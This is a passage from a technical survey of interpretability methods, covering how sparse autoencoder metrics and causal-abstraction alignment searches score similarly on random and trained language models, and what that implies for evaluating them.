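If all the activity falls on "vegetables", H is 0. It rises as the activity spreads over more tokens.

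Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones, so even latents in the late layers of random models mostly responded to one token or a few. In the table, for example, a latent in layer 24 of the fully random network responds to "vegetables" and has an entropy of 0 and a score of 0.960. A latent in layer 20 of the trained network responds to the beginnings of surnames, including "Dun" in "Dunham" and "Jol" in "Jolie". It has an entropy of 0.639 but still scores 0.900.

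High entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract. The control has high entropy in every layer because its latents respond to arbitrary tokens, so entropy has to be read together with the score. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse scores. Heap and colleagues found that only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fit their descriptions. An average score over 100 latents hides this difference, because a latent for "vegetables" counts as much as a latent for surnames.

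### Where the sparse structure comes from

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for why a dictionary fits the activations of a random network. Text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may create such a structure.

A short calculation supports the first explanation. Suppose the input to a layer is

x = Dz + ε

where z is a list of concepts, most of them close to 0, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

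Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The concepts and their strengths stay the same, but their directions change. In the earlier example, the activation (1.2, 1.6) was twice the direction (0.6, 0.8). A random matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 1) turns the activation into (4, 0.4) and the direction into (2, 0.2), so the activation is still twice a single direction. An SAE trained on the new vectors could find that direction just as well.

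This calculation leaves out the nonlinear functions that real layers also contain. Heap and colleagues therefore generated artificial data from 512 concepts, with about five present at a time, and represented it as vectors with 256 entries. They passed these vectors through a small random network with a ReLU and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the outputs. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random noise of the same mean and variance.

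Before the inputs passed through the random network, SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the artificial data than to reconstruct the noise equally accurately. Afterwards the difference was small, which suggests that the random network's outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input. Real word vectors were only somewhat sparser than noise, and passing them through a random network made them sparser. These results favour the second explanation, but Heap and colleagues found some support for both and do not say which one dominates in a full transformer.

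Neither explanation fully accounts for the scores. Sparse activations are easy to rebuild from a few latents, but those latents need not correspond to anything a person could name. For latents to be nameable, a token has to produce a similar activation each time it appears. This happens in a random transformer because each token has a fixed vector, which skip connections carry into later layers. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents can then have a separate latent for each of many common tokens. The same consistency in token activations let probes on untrained networks look up words and their neighbours.

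### Comparisons that favoured the trained network

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared an SAE trained on a trained network with one trained on a random network, and concluded that they could tell the two apart. They used a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and randomized it by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement. Many of the latents from the randomized network responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations that made much sense.

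The results in the appendix to their paper are less favourable. The trained network did better when scored by hand, but the random network had a higher median on the automated score, which was based on simulation. The random network's single-token latents were easy to predict and scored very well, while its other latents scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. Among latents that responded to more than one token, the trained network's scored higher.

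Bricken and colleagues had already seen the automated score fail in this comparison. They based their conclusion on reading the latents and separating the two groups, which is consistent with what Heap and colleagues found using entropy. The scoring rules also produced part of the advantage in the manual scores, because they gave points if a latent raised the probability of next words that fit, and latents in a network with shuffled weights got none of these points.

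Heap and colleagues also cite Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), who used SAEs to distinguish networks trained on board games from random ones. A game has a known position at every move, so researchers can check latents against facts about the board instead of asking whether a description sounds right and predicts well. A latent for a single move would do badly on such a test if the position depends on many earlier moves. Ordinary text has no comparable set of known facts to check latents against, so this approach is hard to extend to language models.

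Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (*SAEBench*, 2025) came closer by using labelled text. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-1B, using both the fully trained model and the untrained model at step 0, and compared them on several tests. When scored by detection, descriptions of the trained model's latents did only slightly better than descriptions of the untrained model's. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference between detection and fuzzing may explain some of their disagreement with Heap and colleagues, but Heap and colleagues also found similar results for trained and random models when they used detection.

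Two tests that use labeled data separated the models much more clearly, and SAEs on the trained model did significantly better on both. In sparse probing, a classifier must recognize a concept such as sentiment using only one or a few latents. The other test starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example with only male professors and female nurses. The researchers then switch off the latents most related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart.

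This is good evidence that the trained model's latents contain more information, though part of the gap between the two models comes from their activations rather than the SAE. A probe with access to the whole activation reached 94 percent accuracy on the trained model and 84 percent on the random one. The random model scored higher on a third test, which measures how much more accuracy a probe for one concept loses than probes for other concepts when researchers switch off that concept's latents. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

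### When the random network really is simple

A defender of SAEs can reply that the explanations were correct. If a random network mostly passes along the identity of each token, an SAE that finds a latent for "vegetables" has described its activations correctly. Similar explanations for a random and a trained network can both be right if the two networks share the property being described.

The entropy results support this reply. The latents of trained and random networks differ as one would expect if SAEs respond to the model, so the experiment shows that the score is insensitive, not that the explanations are. Heap and colleagues later moved towards this position. An early version of their paper suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into the computations a model has learned. The ICLR 2026 version, renamed *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*,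 criticizes the metrics, and in it Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming that SAEs capture only what a random network contains.

But the reply supports a weaker claim than many users of SAEs want. The latent for "vegetables" describes an activation, but it would probably also appear in the dictionaries of many untrained random networks, because it comes from the text. As with probes, finding a latent doesn't show that the network uses it. Bricken and colleagues point out that the later part of the network plays no role in training the SAE, so testing a latent's effects there provides independent evidence.

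They ran such a test by giving a language model the description of a latent and asking which words the latent should make more likely. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.5, the same as guessing, for the random network. Unlike the score based on when a latent is active, this one distinguished the two networks, though random output weights make it almost impossible for the random network to do well.

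In Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although they trained the SAE only on text. Token identity can't explain a latent that responds to both. The researchers also found that changing the activity of latents could steer the model's behaviour in ways that matched their interpretations. These findings are much better evidence that the model learned something than a high average score is. But they concern selected latents, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for testing whether their latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

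## Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on random language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the opposite in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed some of an SAE's weights at random values, trained the rest as usual on a trained language model, and compared the result with a fully trained SAE. If both SAEs get equally high scores, the score can't show that the fixed weights would learn anything useful if they were trained. It may still reflect what the other weights learned, so the comparison depends on how much of the SAE really stays random.

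### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from a few of them:

x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were active at once. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at once. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Explained variance measured reconstruction quality, from 0 for always guessing the average to 1 for a perfect copy.

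The test covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. TopK keeps the most active latents for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the most active across a whole batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although they explained 67 percent of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 data points and the rarest about once in 300,000. Three of the four designs then explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while the fourth, TopK, did better. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

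The SAEs recovered low percentages of the features, but almost all the features they did recover were among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all activity, so an SAE that finds them covers most of the activity in the data even though it misses most of the features. It is still little help to someone looking for a rare concept.

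The task is also hard. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 20 active features produce a false signal of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 along the direction of an inactive one. An active feature produces a signal of about 1, and dozens of the more than 3,000 inactive features will have a false signal that large by chance. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction objective causes the poor recovery, but it can't be the whole explanation, because TopK minimizes the same reconstruction error and still recovered more features than the other designs.

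Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at once, and some depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". Their paper, *SynthSAEBench*, also found that better reconstruction did not always mean better feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly but recovered features best. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, improved reconstruction without learning the true features.

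When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this dataset, Matryoshka came last and TopK first. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. The two groups used different settings and measures of recovery, which may explain the reversal, but the reversal makes any general ranking of the designs doubtful.

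### Freezing parts of an SAE on Gemma and Llama

An SAE's encoder determines how active each latent is, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- frozen decoder: the directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns
- soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, while the encoder learns freely
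- frozen encoder: the encoder's vectors are random and fixed, so the SAE learns only the activity thresholds and the decoder

They trained all the autoencoders on activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B (layers 12 and 19) and Llama-3-8B (layer 16), over 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The average number of active latents, called L0, ranged from 80 to 320.

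Besides reconstruction and auto-interpretability, they used two tests from SAEBench, sparse probing (with one or five latents) and an editing test called RAVEL. RAVEL checks whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, they replace some latents at the word "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo". The model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5.

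The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

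In the abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, since the soft-frozen decoder is worse at probing and the frozen decoder is much worse at reconstruction and editing.

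The results for JumpReLU are similar, with an explained variance of 0.58 for the frozen decoder and 0.85 for the trained SAE. At the higher values of L0, the BatchTopK frozen decoder scored roughly 0.55 to 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, so the frozen decoder gained roughly 0.05 to 0.12 over that baseline, and the trained SAE 0.22 to 0.24. The frozen decoder did match the trained SAE on probing with one latent, scoring 0.70 at an L0 of 225. The researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution fitted to the overall spread of the activations, so they were not completely arbitrary. With uniformly random directions, explained variance in the BatchTopK experiment fell further, to 0.43.

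Two SAE designs, three layers and five frozen variants gave 30 comparisons for each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one latent and in 20 on editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so a difference that isn't significant is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

On the other two layers, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, the frozen SAEs also scored close to the trained ones on editing, but here the trained SAEs could hardly edit anything. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, and the frozen ones 0.48 to 0.52. One JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.485 on Llama even though it explained none of the variance and probed no better than chance.

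In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 200 latents per SAE and used it to judge whether new passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE, but only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. Some of the best latents in the two baselines responded to recognizable themes, such as kind words, future deadlines and the names of sports teams. A random encoder can produce such latents because related texts tend to have similar activations, so a random direction with a high threshold sometimes picks out one group of them.

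### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it leaves considerable room to learn. If u is a latent's starting direction and w is any direction perpendicular to it, the constraint allows

d = 0.8u + 0.6w

which has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The SAE can choose w freely. If the start is (1, 0) and a useful feature points along (0, 1), the latent can move to (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature.

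Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02 in magnitude. A soft-frozen latent's cosine similarity to a feature can be about 29 times that of a typical random latent.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that these latents are too constrained to have found real features. They calculate that the chance that any latent starts within 0.8 of a given feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. The calculation rules out close alignment with an arbitrary feature, but not the partial alignment in the example.

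They also tried stricter limits. The table also includes results for a decoder whose directions are uniformly random and completely fixed, with the same kind of SAE on the same layer.

| Minimum similarity with the start | Maximum length of the learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
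| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize how stable probing and editing performance are between 0.80 and 0.95. But editing performance drops sharply when the directions can't move at all. An SAE has about four fifths of the trained SAE's advantage over an edit that does nothing when its learned part is at most 0.31, but less than a third when it has no learned part. Small learned adjustments to the directions therefore seem to account for much of the editing performance. Probing shows no such trend, and the completely frozen decoder does slightly better on it than the soft-frozen ones.

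The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5 percent of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86, while most directions were still near their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training and suspect that SAEs mostly make efficient use of the directions they start with.

However, directions can keep improving after reconstruction has levelled off. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares SAEs trained from different random starts. On a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 passes through the training data, but the directions in different SAEs grew more alike for over 1,000 passes.

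*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starts and reports matches for 91.8 percent of the directions in dictionaries with 512 latents, 87.0 percent with 4,096 and 54.5 percent with 32,768. Directions that mostly kept their random starting values would rarely match, so the activations clearly shape many of them. The share falls as dictionaries grow, though, and Korznikov and colleagues used even larger ones. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the directions are the model's own features, since regularities in the text could produce the same directions in both SAEs.

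### Scores that use only half of the SAE

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the scores in SAEBench, which he had helped develop. He took a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder directions, so that every latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. He also built an SAE with entirely random weights and set its threshold to give the same L0 as the public SAE.

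| SAE | Sparse probing, five latents | Auto-interpretability | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and auto-interpretability depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, so shuffling the decoder can't affect either score, apart from noise. Because probing doesn't use the decoder's directions, the frozen decoder's good probing result suggests only that training with random directions doesn't harm the encoder much. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for both scores, and it did worse than the trained SAE on each.

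The SAE with random weights is clearly worse on all three measures, so none of them is completely insensitive to what an SAE has learned. But a probing score of 0.744 would look respectable on its own. Chanin warns that a casual user might mistake such an SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

Chanin also found problems with two other SAEBench tests. One removes a bias from a classifier by switching off latents. Karvonen and colleagues had found that this test separated the trained Pythia model from the untrained one. Its score fell to about 0 for both the shuffled and the random SAE, so it detects severe damage. But on artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The score also fell during training for two of four SAEs on Gemma at the standard setting. The test is therefore a poor way to choose between two reasonable SAEs, and the earlier result on Pythia is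 less reassuring than it seemed.

On the same artificial data, sparse probing accuracy did track how well SAEs recovered the true features, but it was already too close to its maximum to show much improvement. When probes used 16 latents to detect a single feature, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

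Good probing accuracy doesn't require an SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a dictionary built without training or text, directly from a model's unembedding matrix, the weights that turn its final activations into scores for the next token. With one latent, its probing accuracy was 0.837, against 0.891 for a trained SAE, and with 50 latents the two were equal. This dictionary isn't random, because the unembedding matrix comes from the trained model. The result suggests that an SAE can score well on sparse probing by capturing information that is already easy to read from the model's weights.

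Korznikov and colleagues have since narrowed their conclusion. The abstract of their February 2026 preprint ends by suggesting that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract listed for the ICML 2026 conference concludes that current metrics aren't enough to establish that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The evidence supports the narrower claim much better.

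### Earlier comparisons with random directions

SAE researchers had used random baselines before, with more favourable results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAE latents in a small Pythia model with random directions, single entries of the activations, and directions from two classical statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). They scored 150 features of each kind by simulation. The SAE latents were far easier to describe on average, but their advantage shrank in later layers. ICA caught up by layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in the last layer.

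Sparsity may help reconcile the two sets of results. Cunningham and colleagues measured a random direction's activity by projecting activations onto it and replacing negative values with 0. Without a higher threshold, such a direction can be active on a large share of all tokens, which a short description will rarely cover. SAE latents are active on few tokens, so part of their advantage may have come from sparsity rather than from their learned directions. The frozen encoder separates these two effects because its directions are random but its thresholds keep each latent inactive on most tokens. Most of its latents still scored well below the trained average of 0.90, so learned directions help too.

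Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether their features affect the model's behaviour. They gave the model sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives a snack to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. They could change the answer with fewer and smaller edits to the SAE's features than to PCA components. This is evidence that the SAE's directions affect the model's behaviour, but the comparison did not include random directions.

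*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used the same task to test whether adding and removing a few latents could change one attribute of a sentence, such as a name. SAEs trained on sentences from the task came close to a dictionary the researchers had built by hand from known attributes. SAEs trained on general text did worse on this test and two others. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the general SAEs were also tuned less, so the choice of data may not explain the whole difference.

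### Whether SAEs help in practice

Another way to find out whether an SAE has learned something useful is to compare it with simpler tools on a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They expected good latents to help a probe most under difficult conditions, so they tested four: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. If an SAE has already isolated the relevant concept, a probe should need fewer examples to find it and be less likely to learn the wrong pattern. But according to Chanin's summary, probes on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations.

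Chanin cites two further negative results from 2025. AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, found that SAEs were worse at changing a model's behaviour than either prompting it or adding the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. A team at Google DeepMind found similar weaknesses on a safety-related probing task and gave SAE research a lower priority.

Latents that do poorly in such a comparison aren't necessarily arbitrary. Logistic regression is trained on labels for the concept being tested, whereas the SAE was trained without any information about which concepts would be tested. An SAE might also reveal concepts that nobody had thought to label, which these tests don't measure. Still, if the SAEs had performed better, that would have been independent evidence that they find concepts the model uses.

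The steering result is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page of annotated lyrics about interpretability on Stanford University's website, points to a reply to AxBench titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. Even if the reply is right, it would not overturn the probing results, where the competing method was a simple linear classifier.

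## Causal alignments found in random networks

A probe can find a property in a network's activations that never affects the output. Intervening on the network was meant to solve this problem. If researchers replace the activations thought to record a sentence's tense, and the output changes to match the other tense, the network seems to be using those activations. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that a popular method of this kind can succeed on networks that have learned nothing. With a flexible enough search, the method matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights.

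### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, defines when a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes a network. An alignment map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, such as "the first two objects are the same". The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change inside the network.

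Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a source input and record part of its internal state, then run it on a base input with that part replaced by the recorded values. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm to work out what the answer should be. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

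Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. It answers "true" if its output is positive:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The proposed algorithm stores x₁ and x₂ in two variables and checks that both are 1. Suppose we align h₁ with the first variable and h₂ with the second, and let the base input be (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). Replacing the first variable's value with its value from the source gives the algorithm two 1s, so it outputs "true". The same swap in the network combines h₁ = 0.60 from the source with h₂ = 0.94 from the base, so the output is −0.26, which means "false". This alignment fails even though the network is right on every ordinary input.

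The problem is that each hidden unit mixes the two inputs, because the weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden state back gives two coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate now turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). In the original units, this state is (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, or "true". With this rotation, IIA is 100 percent.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from examples. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets. A program then picks many pairs of base and source inputs, computes the algorithm's answer for each pair, and adjusts the rotation until the network gives those answers after the swaps. The network's weights stay fixed. The search therefore rewards any rotation that makes the network behave like the algorithm under swaps, whether or not the network works that way without them.

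Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. On a small trained network, DAS reached 100 percent IIA for an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair.

It also reached 100 percent on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The proposed variable recorded whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the matching state contained separate representations of the two words instead of the relation between them. Even with a perfect IIA, it can be unclear what a state represents.

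### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible map, which lets researchers translate activations into variables, make a swap and translate back. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a map with perfect IIA exists for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task.

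The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and for every possible answer, each layer must have some activation that makes the layers above output that answer. The theorem also requires that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can, and that the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order. The network must also already solve the task.

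The tiny network above can illustrate the proof, using an algorithm that stores x₁ in a variable V and then computes "V and x₂". Different inputs give different hidden states, so an alignment map can identify the input from the hidden state and write a code for the whole input into each of two coordinates. The first coordinate stands for V, and the second is spare. The base (0, 1) becomes the pair ("01", "01"), and the source (1, 1) becomes ("11", "11").

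Swapping V gives the pair ("11", "01"). This pair determines the correct output, which is "true" because V, from the source, and x₂, from the base, are both 1. The map has to translate the pair back into a hidden state. No ordinary input produces the pair, so the map can assign it any unused state that makes the network output "true", such as (5, 5). Doing the same for every mixed pair gives an IIA of 100 percent.

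The alignment map runs the algorithm itself. It decodes the input, computes the answer and writes back a state that produces that answer. The network only has to keep inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely keep inputs distinct. Pimentel and colleagues similarly argue that a perfect probe would do as well on a random network as on a trained one.

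The theorem doesn't strictly cover random networks, because they don't solve the task. It also doesn't show whether anyone could find the required map from a limited number of examples. Answering both questions requires experiments.

### Alignment maps in practice

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map uses the network's units as they are. The linear map is the kind DAS learns. The non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network designed to be invertible, which becomes more powerful with more layers or units.

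They first used the hierarchical equality task, with each object represented by four random numbers, and a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the two comparisons are no longer stored separately there. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map.

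On networks with random weights, the most powerful map exceeded 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Simpler maps did better as the network trained. The test swaps used new random objects, so the map hadn't just memorized its training examples and had probably learned to compare the objects itself.

The theorem's prediction failed for one algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network apparently kept inputs distinct. The RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not the full training set. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet wasn't powerful enough to learn the map the theorem describes.

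Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task combined three comparisons, and two algorithms could solve it by grouping them differently. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer and another to use the second algorithm. Linear maps identified the right algorithm in each case. Its IIA was close to 100 percent, while the wrong algorithm's was about 75 percent in the first network and 65 percent in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly. This is more informative than the result on random networks, because it shows the method failing to distinguish two real mechanisms.

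The language models were Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their task was indirect object identification, which Cunningham and colleagues also used to test SAE features. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Only the two largest models learned the task.

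With non-linear maps, IIA was 100 percent on randomly initialized models of every size. It was lower on the two small models after training, possibly because their activations had become too similar for the map to separate easily. A random model can reach a perfect score because the only allowed answers are the two names in the sentence, so the map only has to find a state that makes the model rank one above the other.

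Sutter and colleagues also measured IIA in the largest model throughout training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA from the start, while RevNets with one or two layers reached it only later. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only at the end of training, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. How powerful a map must be to reach high IIA may therefore be better evidence of what a network has learned than the IIA of a single powerful map.

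The perfect score on random language models was measured on test sentences that differed from the training sentences but shared names with them. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model on names absent from the map's training data, the non-linear map failed on the random version, which exposed the false alignment. On the trained version, it still worked perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well.

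### Whether to allow only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which are too weak for the construction in the proof. Linear maps also picked out the right algorithm in the networks with known algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give some further support for this choice. They argue that information that is easy to extract with a linear map should also be easy for later layers to use, and they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear way.

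Sutter and colleagues reply that this restriction assumes networks store information linearly. If they don't, a linear map can miss a variable that the network uses. This happens in some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which encode a symbol's identity as a vector's direction and the symbol's position as the vector's length. Researchers also can't use a method that assumes linear storage to show that storage is linear. But if they drop the assumption, they have no principled way to decide how powerful the map may be. This is the same trade-off between capacity and accuracy that divided researchers on probes.

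Linear maps may have learned part of the task too, since their IIA was higher than the network's own accuracy in some of the experiments. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect that the network stores information linearly, and otherwise say the choice depends on the case.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it to an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementation is defined loosely enough, physical systems implement computations that nobody would want to attribute to them. Geiger, Harding and Icard would say that a network implements any algorithm for which an alignment map exists, since the map lets people control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation.

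They illustrate this with a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer. No part of it represents whether the second pair matches, but a translation can create that variable because the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two values agree. The translated circuit behaves like one that compares both pairs, even under interventions, although many people would deny that the original circuit works this way.

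Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a good explanation should predict behaviour in new situations. For example, a child who really compares both pairs should also succeed when arrows replace the faces used in the first test. The experiment with new names supports this standard, which doesn't assume linear storage. But testing on unseen examples of the same kind isn't enough, because alignment maps for random networks did well on new random objects in the equality task.

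### Misleading swaps with linear maps

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already argued that a swap along a single direction can mislead. They constructed a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal. Suppose we swap activations along the direction halfway between the first two units, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as it would if the swap had replaced the signal. But the swap used the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which never happens when the network runs normally.

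Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find two directions that encode which name comes first, one in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The residual stream is the running total that skip connections carry from layer to layer. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computations. For the residual stream, this was the part that has no effect on three attention heads that copy the right name.

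The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 percent, the preference is gone on average.

| Swapped state | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
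| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP depended heavily on the ignored part, and swapping the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream had neither problem. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and report finding a direction with an even stronger effect. This suggests that such a direction can exist even if the MLP has learned nothing about names. The result concerns only the MLP, because the rest of GPT-2 stayed trained.

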